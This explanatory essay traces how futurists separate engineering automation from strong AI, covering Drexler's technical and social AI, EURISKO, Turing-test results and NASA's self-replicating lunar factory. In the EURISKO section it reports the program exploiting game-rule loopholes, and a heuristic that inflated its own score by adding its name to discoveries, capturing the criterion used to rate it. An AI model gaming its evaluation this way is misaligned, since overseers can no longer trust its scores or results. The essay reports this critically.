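# Engineering-scale automation and strong AI: how visions of future technology tell them apart

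## What do narrow AI, strong AI and engineering-scale automation mean?

Engineering-scale automation means machines doing the design, production and construction work of whole industries. In most futurist writing, strong AI means a machine that matches people across the whole range of what a human mind can do. Some authors expect or propose this automation without including a human-like mind in their plans. An example from chip design suggests how such automation might exist without strong AI.

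A digital chip starts as text, a program-like description of what the circuit must do. Before a factory can make the chip, someone has to turn that text into a layout, the exact shape and position of every component and wire on the silicon. In 2018 a team led by the University of California San Diego set out to automate this job completely, with $17.2 million from DARPA, the US military's research agency. UC San Diego reports that the team succeeded after five and a half years. The resulting tool, OpenROAD, generates a manufacturable layout in 24 hours with no human in the loop, according to Kahng and Spyrou in *The OpenROAD Project*. This is skilled work, but it is all OpenROAD can do. The engineer who wrote the description can also ask the customer what the chip is for, notice that two requirements conflict, train a junior colleague, and retrain as an accountant. A machine able to do any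 job she can do would be a different kind of thing from OpenROAD, and improving OpenROAD's layouts would not produce one.

Newer software fits the contrast less neatly. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent, a program in which AI models choose and carry out a long series of steps toward a goal. The team gave it a 219-word requirements document, a reference simulator and some manuals. In 12 hours it wrote the circuit description and the tests for a simple processor, compared the processor's behaviour with the simulator's, traced one fault to instructions that the processor should have discarded after a jump, and ran OpenROAD's scripts to produce the layout. The processor reached 1.48 gigahertz, a little short of the required 1.6, and performs roughly like an Intel Celeron from 2011. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* notes that the team tested the processor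 in simulation and did not have it made. The same article reports that Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, considers designing a graphics processor end to end from a prompt a distant goal. The agent's job was narrow, but it relied on large language models, whose knowledge covers many fields.

### Where the terms came from

Automation means that a machine does work a person used to do. On a conveyor belt or a robot assembly line, engineers fix both the goal and the means beforehand. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) recounts that when engineers began to call some machines "autonomous", they meant only that the machines had some freedom in how to reach a goal that people still set. Engineering-scale automation is the automation of whole industries, including design offices, and the term does not specify what kind of software does the work.

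Narrow AI is a system that is competent, perhaps far beyond any human, only within a limited set of tasks. In a 2005 essay for Forbes, the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil defined it as "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks" (quoted in Treder, 2005, *Advanced Human Intelligence*). His examples were programs that diagnosed heart disease, landed aircraft and made investment decisions for a trillion dollars' worth of funds. He thought modern civilisation would stop functioning if all such software stopped.

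Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks. The earliest known use of the phrase is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about arms races. Gubrud used it for AI that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", from running a mine to planning a battle. Such a system did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious.

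The term reached AI researchers by another route. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and Goertzel emailed friends for a title. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says he heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. His own working title had been "Real AI", but he told an interviewer in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he thought it too provocative, since narrow AI "is also real AI in its own sense". Definitions of AGI still differ, and researchers keep proposing new ways to measure it. Fortune (2026) described a DeepMind paper as only the latest in a string of attempts.

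A general-purpose model is a model trained on broad data that people can apply to many tasks. Large language models are the usual example, though Rehak disputes the label. He grants that people can apply such models in every sector, but denies that this makes them general-purpose in any meaningful way, and classes them as narrow AI along with Go programs and image recognition. This classification poorly fits Design Conductor, in which language models wrote circuit code, reviewed the design and wrote Python scripts to find bugs, none of which a Go program can do. But much of Rehak's doubt is about understanding and reliability, and there he has a point even given this example, because a model may attempt almost everything and do much of it badly. Calling a model general-purpose is therefore a much weaker claim than calling it an AGI.

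### Three meanings of "strong AI"

The philosopher John Searle gave "strong AI" its first meaning in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which separated two views of what computers offer to the study of the mind. On the weak view, a computer is a powerful tool for testing hypotheses. On the strong view, a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" that literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them.

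Searle accepted weak AI but tried to refute strong AI. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules, in English, for matching one string of symbols with another. He knows no Chinese, but he becomes so good at following the rules that his written answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He still understands nothing he writes. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

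Whichever side of that exchange is right, Searle grants from the start that the machine answers perfectly. His strong AI is a thesis about what happens inside the machine, so in his view a machine could do every engineering job on Earth and still have no mind.

Kurzweil used "strong AI" to mean something an outsider could check. In *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005), he defined it as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence". In a set of questions and answers for his book *The Singularity Is Near* the same year, he described it as artificial intelligence at the human level. The difference between range and level seems not to have concerned him. Goertzel objected to the phrase because its natural opposite, "weak AI", was an odd name for the software in IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, a rather strong player, and because philosophers were already using "strong AI" for Searle's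 thesis.

Marine Corps University's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* uses the term in a third way, treating strong AI, AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, an artificial intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. A machine that only matched a competent human at everything would be strong AI by Kurzweil's definition but not by this one.

The ambiguity matters whenever an author says that a plan "does not need strong AI". This could mean that the machines need no inner life, which an engineer can readily accept because nothing in a factory depends on it. It could also mean only that the machines need not be more intelligent than humans, in which case the plan might still use human-level AGI in every design office. Most of the dispute about automation concerns a third meaning, human-level breadth, for which AGI is the clearer name.

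### Four properties inside the word "general"

The word "general" also causes confusion. Rehak's account of what people mean by AGI combines autonomous learning, abstract thinking, creativity, motivation, consciousness and emotion. Existing systems suggest that a machine can have one of these without having the rest or soon gaining them, but someone who thinks of them as a package will assume otherwise.

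Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do, and performance is how well it does them. Deep Blue had high performance but no breadth. Early large language models would attempt a question on nearly any subject, but Marine Corps University describes them as fumbling about and making massive errors. Goertzel makes the same distinction between the generality of an intelligence and its degree. He adds that no real intelligence, including human intelligence, is totally general, so systems can only be more or less broad.

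Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals through its own chosen actions over time. A self-driving car has a fair amount of agency, since it decides for an hour on end when to brake and change lanes, but almost no breadth, since it can only drive. Rehak would object to calling this agency, which for him requires an intention of one's own, a conscious decision and, in the end, responsibility. He would rather speak of "automated driving", because people set the destination and the rules. Even if one accepts his objection, a term is still needed to distinguish software that returns a single answer from software that works toward a result for 12 hours. A language model that answers one question and stops has breadth but very little agency. Krishna and colleagues added agency, without making the models themselves broader, by putting such models inside a program with long-term memory,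 engineering tools and the freedom to choose the next step.

Likeness to humans is the easiest of the four properties to fake, and the one a factory or design office has least use for. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chat program that imitated a psychotherapist by inserting the user's own words into prepared questions. It had almost no breadth, performance or agency, yet people, including professionals, credited it with empathy and personality, which astonished Weizenbaum. Gubrud, by contrast, expected advanced AI to be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and to develop through unexpected forms. ELIZA's likeness to humans was in manner, which is separate from likeness in inner life, the subject of Searle's question.

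### A transformed economy without AGI

The claim that a machine economy could transform the world without AGI is at least coherent, because a technology can have enormous effects for reasons unrelated to how clever its software is. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) assesses atomically precise manufacturing, the assembly of materials with every atom in its intended place. Umbrello and Baum write that this technology does not exist and may not be feasible, but that if it is, its effects on society could be dramatic. They treat AI as one of the areas it would affect, alongside military affairs and space travel. Gubrud likewise treated self-replicating factories and advanced AI as two routes to much the same upheaval, either of which might arrive without the other. These works do not show that narrow software is enough to run such factories, which nobody has built.

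Gubrud also gives a reason for doubt. He argued that people, not materials and technology, set the scale of industrial production, and that automation had always lacked "a general replacement for the human brain". Even with self-replicating factories, he calls the process entirely automated only after adding human-like AI. OpenROAD is a small example of the problem. The layout takes a day, but someone has to write the description first. If some work like that remains in every trade, the supply of people still limits production as a whole.

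Much therefore depends on what "transform" means. An economy could change beyond recognition while people still decided what to build and dealt with unforeseen problems. The claim that an economy could run without people is much stronger, and it depends on who or what would take over those tasks. The definition of AGI can also settle the question by accident. If AGI means whatever can replace people in every phase of industry, which is close to Gubrud's wording, then full automation without AGI is nearly a contradiction. A large collection of separate systems could avoid the contradiction if each covered its own part of industry and none could reason from general knowledge, which his definition also requires.

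Some writers leave AGI out of their plans because they consider it unnecessary and others because they consider it unpredictable, and different evidence would count against each view. A single essential industrial task that narrow systems could not do would refute the first. The second concerns what anyone can know, either about when AGI will come or about what would follow. Its extreme version is the "technological singularity" of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, which Gubrud describes as a horizon beyond which it is impossible to see. Unpredictability is a reason to keep AGI out of a calculation, but not a reason to think that AGI will not arrive.

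Others call AGI undesirable, usually because they think it dangerous. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) would like humankind to keep postponing such machines until someone can guarantee their safety, but he does not count on this. Without effective regulation, he expects a messy series of small improvements to blur the line between narrow AI and AGI until some machines have crossed it. Bess thus holds, without contradiction, that AGI is both undesirable and likely.

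The outright claim that AGI is impossible is rarer. Rehak comes close to it. He sees no reliable evidence that anyone can build AGI on current computer architectures, and he reports that many experts doubt a digital computer could ever be an AGI. Searle's argument, which readers sometimes cite for this claim, is about minds and leaves open how much a program without a mind could do. He also accepted that some machines can think, since he counted brains as machines.

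A forecaster can also leave AGI out of one part of a forecast and still expect it soon. Kurzweil listed nanotechnology and strong AI as separate revolutions but expected both in the 2020s. He expected nanotechnology to bring table-top devices that could make almost anything from cheap raw materials.

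## How did Eric Drexler separate automated engineering from human-like AI in 1986?

Kurzweil's table-top factories owe much to *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the American engineer Eric Drexler introduced a wide readership to assemblers, molecular machines that would build objects by placing atoms according to a design. If assemblers could make almost anything that someone had designed, design would be the slow part of industry. In Chapter 5, "Thinking Machines", Drexler considers how much of that design work computers could take over, and how much like people they would have to be to do it.

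Drexler divides AI by its subject matter. Technical AI deals with the physical world, and its main product is automated engineering, software that generates and tests designs from a stated goal. Social AI deals with human minds. Its best-known standard is the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Drexler allows that one system may show both kinds of AI, so the terms describe abilities rather than types of machine. The distinction also differs from the one between narrow and general AI, because a technical AI could cover every branch of engineering and still be very poor at conversation.

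### From drafting aid to automated engineer

Drexler's path to automated engineering starts with tools that engineers already had in 1986. With computer-aided design, an engineer draws a part on a screen and the computer tracks the geometry and does calculations, but the engineer makes every choice. A silicon compiler makes some of the choices by translating a description of what a chip should do into a layout, as OpenROAD now does for much larger circuits. The path ends with systems that accept a goal, generate candidate designs, test them and return one that works.

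The compilers fall short of that end point because they apply methods that people wrote into them, while a good engineer sometimes finds a new one. As evidence that a program could also find new methods, Drexler cited EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat had built at Stanford University. It ran on heuristics, or rules of thumb. The program stored each concept as a record with labelled slots, one of which gave the concept's worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. It stored its heuristics in the same form, so that one heuristic could inspect, alter or replace another. The program became famous because of a game, but *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 account of it, describes results in eight fields, including set theory, programming and chip design.

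In Traveller, a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules, each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. A ship had about 50 parameters with around ten values each, giving roughly 10^50 possible designs for a single ship, and a fleet could have 100 ships. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a sensible starting fleet of twenty large vessels. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the new version and the old one, compared the winner with the loser, and wrote rules that would have favoured the winner. If several rules fitted, it built fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and tested them against each other. The first changes were random, but the surviving rules soon guided later changes. The worth assigned to energy guns, for example, fell from 500 to 100 after many simulated battles showed that a ship could carry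 enough armour to make them ineffective.

The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, thickly armoured and covered in small weapons. Most of the human finalists brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun, which was close to the best fleet by the game designers' calculations. In a typical battle EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank only five, but after four exchanges it had 46 ships left and its opponent had one.

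EURISKO won the national championship in July 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, and announced the final version only a week or so before the 1982 tournament, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). The new rules made many of the old designs illegal or useless. The program still had its more general heuristics, such as one that favoured nearly extreme solutions, and it won again. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers threatened to end the tournaments if he won a third time, so he stayed away.

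Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first victory and EURISKO 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone. The program had run for 1,300 hours, mostly overnight, and each morning he deleted heuristics that he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. Drexler repeats this split, so he openly presented his best example of machine invention as a partnership. A human also carried out the last step of the 1981 final, which was a social task in Drexler's terms. Lenat explained to his opponent that if EURISKO's side was losing, it could leave one tiny, unhittable ship in the front line, repair all the others behind it and start the battle again, for ever. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

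### What later examination found about EURISKO

Lenat himself made the first correction, writing that the program had found loopholes in the rules and little that would apply to real naval design. Under those rules, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat thought the program's lack of common sense helped, because human players applied ideas from real warfare and never looked for such loopholes.

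This supports Drexler up to a point, because a program with no understanding of ships or war out-designed people who understood both. But Traveller's rules defined everything that could affect a battle, so a simulated battle was as good a test as a real one. An engineer's simulator only approximates steel, heat and air, and a program that is good at finding loopholes will find the ones in the simulator too. Someone then has to notice that the winning design would not work.

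James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, worked with EURISKO on chip design. The program began with charge carriers moving through semiconductors and quickly rediscovered known devices, including a standard type of transistor. Gibbons decided that this level was too low, so the team moved up to conduction paths, and he agreed to find a way to build any interesting design in hardware. EURISKO then produced a compact device that computes two logical functions at once, which Lenat counted as a real success. It also designed a memory cell that was less practical. Lenat wrote that the most efficient way to build it was on the surface of a Möbius strip.

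The program also found loopholes in itself. One new heuristic's worth rose almost to the maximum, and Lenat found that it merely added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on open-ended AI, describes such heuristics as parasites that captured the criterion the program used to score them.

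Other criticism concerned where EURISKO's ideas came from. The program grew out of Lenat's earlier Automated Mathematician, or AM, which started from 115 concepts of set theory and worked its way to prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, its share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, concluded that representation was crucial. AM wrote its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language with deep ties to mathematics, so a small change to one program often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. The same kind of change to a heuristic almost always produced a useless one, until Lenat designed a new language for heuristics. Some of the apparent inventiveness therefore came from the people who designed the notation.

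Kenneth Haase, who was rebuilding the "controversial" program at MIT, thought this explanation correct but incomplete. In *Discovery Systems* (1986), he gave at least as much credit to the way AM defined new concepts and then searched with them. Multiplication was only one small step from AM's starting point, so an exhaustive search would have found it eventually. In Haase's view, the concepts that AM defined along the way led it to such discoveries and marked them as interesting. He was less enthusiastic about EURISKO's main novelty, the use of heuristics to repair other heuristics. Alone, this seemed not to have kept the program's growing vocabulary consistent, though he thought it would be unfair to condemn the idea outright.

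For decades outsiders could not check any of this against the program, because Lenat kept the source code to himself. He died in 2023, and enthusiasts found the files that November in a public archive of Stanford's old AI laboratory, according to White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. EURISKO now runs again on a revived version of its original Lisp system, and seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions. A 2024 post on a Traveller forum, *eurisko lives*, said that the people working on it had not yet released the fleet-design material. A rerun without the morning weeding would show much more clearly what the program's 40 per cent consisted of.

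Lenat's own later view is the most awkward for Drexler. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) asks why learning programs do not keep learning until they become generally intelligent. He answers that people learn at the fringe of what they already know, and that even EURISKO had only about ten thousand pieces of knowledge, compared with a billion for a six-year-old. By then he was directing Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge by hand until the system could learn mostly on its own. He expected this to happen around 1994, but it did not. *Lenat's creativity* (1993) reports his conclusion that AM and EURISKO had ultimately failed as creative discovery systems.

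If Lenat was right, a design program can keep inventing only if it has much of the broad knowledge that a purely technical AI might lack. Drexler has a partial answer, because his design systems did not have to grow into general intelligences. Engineers could supply new concepts and heuristics for each field, as Lenat did for Traveller. But the systems would then still depend on engineers, so they would speed up engineering without fully automating it.

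### Drexler's case for treating engineering separately

Drexler first argues that in the technology race between companies and between states, a machine that designs things matters more than one that converses. Better design systems speed up the development of all other hardware, including the computers that run the next design systems. This seems right as far as it goes, but it understates how much of engineering is conversation. The engineer in the previous section uses social skills to find out what to design when she asks her customer what the chip is for.

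Drexler also thought that automated engineering might be easier than passing a Turing test. There is good reason to expect this, because physics does not change from one project to the next, and an engineer can often calculate whether a part will bear its load. A machine that imitates a person, however, has to be ready for anything a judge may bring up while trying to catch it out.

Technical AI already existed in part by 1986. Computer-aided design was in daily use, silicon compilers worked, and EURISKO had won its tournaments. These successes show that automating engineering can begin, but they are weaker evidence that it can be finished, because programmers naturally automate the best-defined tasks first and the remaining tasks may be of a different kind.

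The last argument concerns the audience. A machine with a mind upsets people for religious, philosophical or personal reasons, while a machine that lays out circuits mostly does not. These reactions have no bearing on what is feasible, but separating the two kinds of machine lets a reader who rejects thinking machines altogether take the rest of Drexler's forecast seriously. That was very useful for a popular book in 1986.

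Drexler argues that genuine AI, the kind that would match a human mind, would need new science, which puts it "beyond firm projection". His reasoning is that nobody can describe a scientific discovery before making it, but an engineer can work out today what known physical laws permit, a method he later called exploratory engineering. He therefore has two independent reasons to leave human-like AI out of his forecast. Automated engineering does not require it, and nobody can say when or how it will come.

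### The million-fold design engine

Drexler says that genuine AI "will arrive", and neither reason implies otherwise. He describes a way to build it without a theory of thought. Engineers with molecular tools could study the brain's structure in detail and reproduce it in faster hardware, much as machinists can copy a machine they don't fully understand.

Drexler estimates the speed of brain-like electronic hardware by comparing its parts with the brain's. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, responds in thousandths of a second, and experimental electronic switches were already about a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. Drexler takes the smaller ratio as the limit and concludes that the hardware would think roughly a million times faster than a brain. He calls the comparison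 crude, and it is, because a synapse does more than a switch.

From this speedup of a million to one, he derives an output of one engineer-year of design every ten seconds. A calendar year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the machine would complete a year of uninterrupted thought in 31.6 seconds, about three times his figure. But engineers do not work around the clock. A working year of 50 weeks at 40 hours is 7.2 million seconds, which the machine would complete in 7.2 seconds. Ten seconds corresponds to about 2,800 hours a year, or 55 hours a week, so his figure is sound if the engineer works long hours and the machine never stops.

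The rate of an engineer-year every ten seconds covers only thinking. An engineer also waits for prototypes, measurements and deliveries, which would not speed up along with the hardware. For a designer running a million times faster than a human, a one-day laboratory test would be like a 2,700-year wait. Good simulators would remove some of the waiting, and assemblers would build prototypes faster, but output over a whole project would still fall far short of that rate.

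The larger difficulty is that a working copy of a human brain would have social abilities as well as technical ones, so the fastest engineer in the chapter is also an example of genuine AI. Copying a brain was attractive because nobody had to understand it, but a builder who does not understand it cannot tell which parts could be left out of a machine meant only for design work. Drexler's separation therefore holds for the moderate version of his forecast, in which design software improves step by step, but not for the most dramatic one.

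### Language models passed the Turing test first

The chapter also suggests that automated engineering would come before machines that can pass for human. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego ran the clearest test of whether machines can pass for human in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online panel, and ran 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator spent five minutes in two simultaneous typed conversations, one with a person and one with a machine, then decided which was the person. A machine that nobody could tell from a human would be picked as the person half the time.

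Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of its games. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56 per cent, which was not significantly different from an even split. Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36 per cent of its games. Weizenbaum's ELIZA, then almost sixty years old, won 23 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, without a persona, won 21 per cent. Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Against GPT-4.5 with its persona, interrogators were right 27 per cent of the time.

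Nobody had fully automated engineering by then, or by late 2026, when Nvidia's chief scientist still considered designing a graphics processor from a prompt a distant goal. The order Drexler expected was therefore wrong. He had written only that engineering "may" be easier, but the evidence is against even that. A likely reason is that models can learn to talk from the enormous record of conversations on the internet, which has no comparable record of engineering decisions and their results.

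The two milestones were not equally demanding, though, because five minutes of small talk with a stranger is a small part of social life, while fully automated engineering includes every design job. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly chatted or asked about feelings and opinions. An expert with a whole day would be a much harder judge, and the fall from 73 to 36 per cent without the persona suggests that the result depended heavily on manner. The result therefore does not show that genuine AI, in Drexler's sense, had arrived in 2025.

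Drexler's distinction between social and technical ability still holds, even though the order he expected was reversed. GPT-4.5 strengthens it in one respect, because it passed for human but could not take over the work of a design office. If the two abilities were the same, it should have been able to do both. The reversed order also doesn't affect his claim that design systems matter more to the technology race, or his view that nobody could firmly predict genuine AI. Little in the AI of 1986 suggested that programs would learn conversation from billions of pages of text.

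Drexler's predicted route to automated engineering has held up less well. He expected specialised design tools to improve until they could work from goals, and he treated social AI as a separate matter. OpenROAD fits that prediction, but Design Conductor fits it poorly. It turned a requirements document into a processor layout by using OpenROAD as a tool and leaving the choices to language models, the same kind of system that passes Turing tests. Drexler's own work since 2019 assumes broadly capable AI and examines how to divide it into bounded services.

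## How much intelligence does a self-replicating factory need?

Design software produces only a description, which a machine still has to turn into an object. In *Engines of Creation*, assemblers do this work. Because they can also build more assemblers, Drexler expected production to grow very fast once the first few existed. A machine or factory that can make a working copy of itself is a self-replicating system. Engineers who have worked through the details mostly conclude that such a system could operate with fairly little intelligence of its own. But several of them count only the intelligence on board and leave out the people who design the system, supervise it and step in when something unexpected happens.

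### Copying without understanding

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann set out to show how a machine could reproduce. Many people thought no machine could, and *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) lists some of their arguments. One was that a machine needs a description of itself to build a copy, but the description is part of the machine, so it must include a description of the description, and so on forever. Another was that the machine would have to understand itself, and a part cannot understand the whole.

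Von Neumann's machine avoids both problems. It sits in a "sea" of spare parts and carries a tape of instructions that specifies which part it needs next. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the right one, and either adds it to what it has built so far or throws it back. When it has finished a duplicate body with a blank tape, it copies its own tape onto the blank and switches the new machine on. A builder reads the tape as instructions, and a copier duplicates it mark by mark without interpreting it, so the tape does not have to describe itself and the regress never starts. Nothing in the process comprehends the whole, and the machine follows its instructions, as Freitas and Gilbreath put it, "without really understanding what it is doing".

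This was only an informal sketch. For a proof, von Neumann used an imaginary grid of squares, each of which is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He showed that a pattern on this grid could work as a universal constructor, which builds any pattern of a certain class, including a copy of itself, from a description.

The word "universal" can mislead in the same way as the word "general" in AGI. The constructor contains a general-purpose computer and can build whatever its kit of parts allows, but this breadth does not extend to thinking. It does not choose what to build or notice that a design is bad, and somebody else has to write the tape.

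Von Neumann also assumed that the machine would be supplied with parts, which makes its job much easier than that of a factory that has to start from rock. He knew how important this assumption was, because sufficiently elaborate parts make the problem trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse into another robot that lacks only the fuse.

### NASA's lunar factory

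In the summer of 1980, 18 university teachers and 15 NASA engineers spent ten weeks in Santa Clara, California, studying how space missions could use machine intelligence. One of their four teams designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a "seed" and build more of itself from lunar soil. The seed would weigh 100 tons, very roughly the load that four Apollo missions could have delivered.

The seed would take a year to unpack into a disc 120 metres across. Five paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt soil into basalt slabs for the floor. Mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and bring the soil to chemical plants, which would extract metals and other elements. Other machines would cast and laser-cut these into parts, and robots would assemble them. A roof of solar cells would cover the factory, and a central computer would direct the work. The team estimated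 that the seed could produce its own mass in components every working year.

If each factory built one copy a year, there would be 131,072 factories after 18 working years (36 calendar years by the team's count), and they would make 13 million tons a year. For the same period, the team also gives a figure of about 4 billion tons a year, which was roughly humanity's industrial output at the time. This is about 280 times higher because the team assumed that every existing factory would help build the next one, with no loss from crowding or delay. Coordinating tens of millions of factories that well is more a control problem than a machinery problem.

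The computing requirements for a single seed look modest now. The team estimated that operating the seed would take about 16 billion bits and describing it would take 272 billion. The larger figure is 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, and more than a third of it is a map of the landing site. But these figures measure the space a program would take up, and nobody had written the program. It would have to schedule production, inspect the results, repair the machinery and respond at once to emergencies.

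A technical appendix, *LMF Assembly Sector*, breaks some of this work down into limited skills. The robots would have to assemble about a million parts a year, or one every 31 seconds. A laboratory robot of the time could already assemble 17 parts in 162 seconds, or one every 9.5 seconds. Robots could also pick up parts that were laid out in order, but picking them out of a jumbled bin was still very difficult. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked that robots with good hand-eye coordination would usually just throw a part across the factory to the machine that needed it, but according to the appendix the lunar factory would not need such agility. Assembling electronics was considerably beyond the robots of 1980, and checking that a finished circuit worked still took a person. The appendix suggests that a serious effort might produce the necessary assembly system by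 the end of the decade, but no such system existed by then.

All of these are narrow skills, however difficult, and a large enough set of narrow programs could in principle cover them. Such programs may not be enough for breakdowns that nobody foresaw, and the team left open how to handle those. The factory might run entirely by itself, workers on Earth might control it directly, or the computer might handle routine work under human supervision. People might also live there. The team accepted that a completely autonomous factory was possible in principle, but thought it might be inefficient or uneconomical without a few people on site to deal with unforeseen problems.

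The team's research agenda suggests how unsettled the question was. *Realization*, the team's plan of action, invites proposals on robotics, computer vision and industrial automation, but also on "consciousness, goal-directed behavior, and free will in large-scale systems". *Technology Assessment of Advanced Automation for Space Missions* lists learning and hypothesis formation among the six most important and urgent kinds of technology for the summer study's missions as a whole.

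### Closure in parts and in control

Closure is the share of a self-replicating system's parts that it can make without outside supply. To measure it, an engineer imagines taking the factory apart and asks whether the factory could have made each piece. Any piece it could not make requires another machine, whose own parts may require still more machines.

According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), the list of parts stops growing only if making each part requires, on average, less than one new part. Otherwise it grows forever and full closure is impossible. A factory that starts with *n* parts, each requiring *r* new ones on average, ends up with *n*/(1 − *r*) parts. At *r* = 0.5 the list doubles, and at *r* = 0.9 it grows tenfold. We could therefore prove that closure is possible and still know little about how big the factory would have to be. Freitas and Zachary admit that nobody knew the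 minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

Full closure also takes a lot of raw material. The NASA team calculated that a factory made of only 18 chemical elements would have to process 45 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of itself to get everything it needed. A factory that used the 84 elements in the team's model of American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms. But either could reach 90 per cent closure with no more than 14 kilograms. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 or 95 per cent and import the rest as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

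The team applied the same idea to control. A factory has information closure if it can command all the processes of its own construction. If people or computers on Earth have to supervise it, its information closure is only partial, and human intelligence is one more vitamin. The comparison is useful because the last few per cent of control are probably also the hardest to automate. A program can learn to clear a jam that happens every day, but fixing a fault that happens once in ten years, in a machine that no human has seen, may take something close to an engineer's general knowledge.

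Intelligence is also easier to import than ball bearings because advice can be sent by radio, and a signal takes only about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return. A lunar factory could therefore import a great deal of thinking with very little transport cost, although the people doing the thinking would have to be paid. A later paper, *Are self replicating machines feasible*, treats nearly complete closure in matter, energy and information as the most critical issue for self-replication. That standard is right for a machine that has to work without help, but a machine supervised by a few hundred people could transform the lunar economy without meeting it.

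### What Freitas and Merkle counted

Robert Freitas, who had co-edited the NASA study, returned to the question with the computer scientist Ralph Merkle in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). They compared the computing that small machines would need with estimates for a human-level AI. Their examples of small machines were proposed medical nanorobots, devices the size of a cell or smaller that would work inside the body.

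| System | Operations per second | Bits of storage |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial red blood cell | 10³ | – |
| Artificial white blood cell | 10⁶ | – |
| Cell-repair robot | 10⁶ to 10⁹ | – |
| Replicators, from software to organisms | – | 10² to 10¹² |
| Human-equivalent AI | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |

Even the cell-repair robot would need only a ten-thousandth to a billionth of the processing of a human-equivalent AI. The storage figure for the AI assumes one bit per synapse in the brain. Freitas and Merkle concluded that replication is "a rather simple activity when compared to intelligence", and that nobody would put an AI on board a replicator unless that was the main purpose of building it. An AI would require much more memory and processing, make the machine much harder to design, and increase the danger to the public.

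The numbers are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The processing figures show how little computing a small machine can get by with, but none of the medical robots in the comparison copies itself, so the figures don't show how much a replicator needs. The smallest replicators in the storage column are programs of 16 to 808 bits that copy themselves inside a computer that supplies everything else, much as Freitas and Gilbreath's robot needs to add only a fuse.

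The storage comparison also measures different things, because Freitas and Merkle count the bits in a replicator's blueprint but the bits in a working brain for intelligence. One of their replicators is the human being, whose genome has about 6 billion bits, or fewer than 100 million after compression by their estimate. That small blueprint produces a replicator with human-level intelligence, given a mother and some twenty years of upbringing. Estimates of how much the finished mind contains settle little, because the figures Freitas and Merkle cite range from 1.6 billion bits, for what a person can consciously recall, up to 10²⁰. The NASA seed's memory was 170 times the lowest figure.

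More importantly, all of these figures cover only the control a machine needs on board. An artificial blood cell could get by on a thousand operations per second only because someone had already worked out what it should do in every condition it was likely to meet. Von Neumann's tape likewise takes no intelligence to follow but might take a great deal to write. The estimates therefore concern where the intelligence has to be once a self-replicating factory is running, and leave open whether one could exist without general intelligence somewhere in its history.

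### A human's worth of computing on one chip

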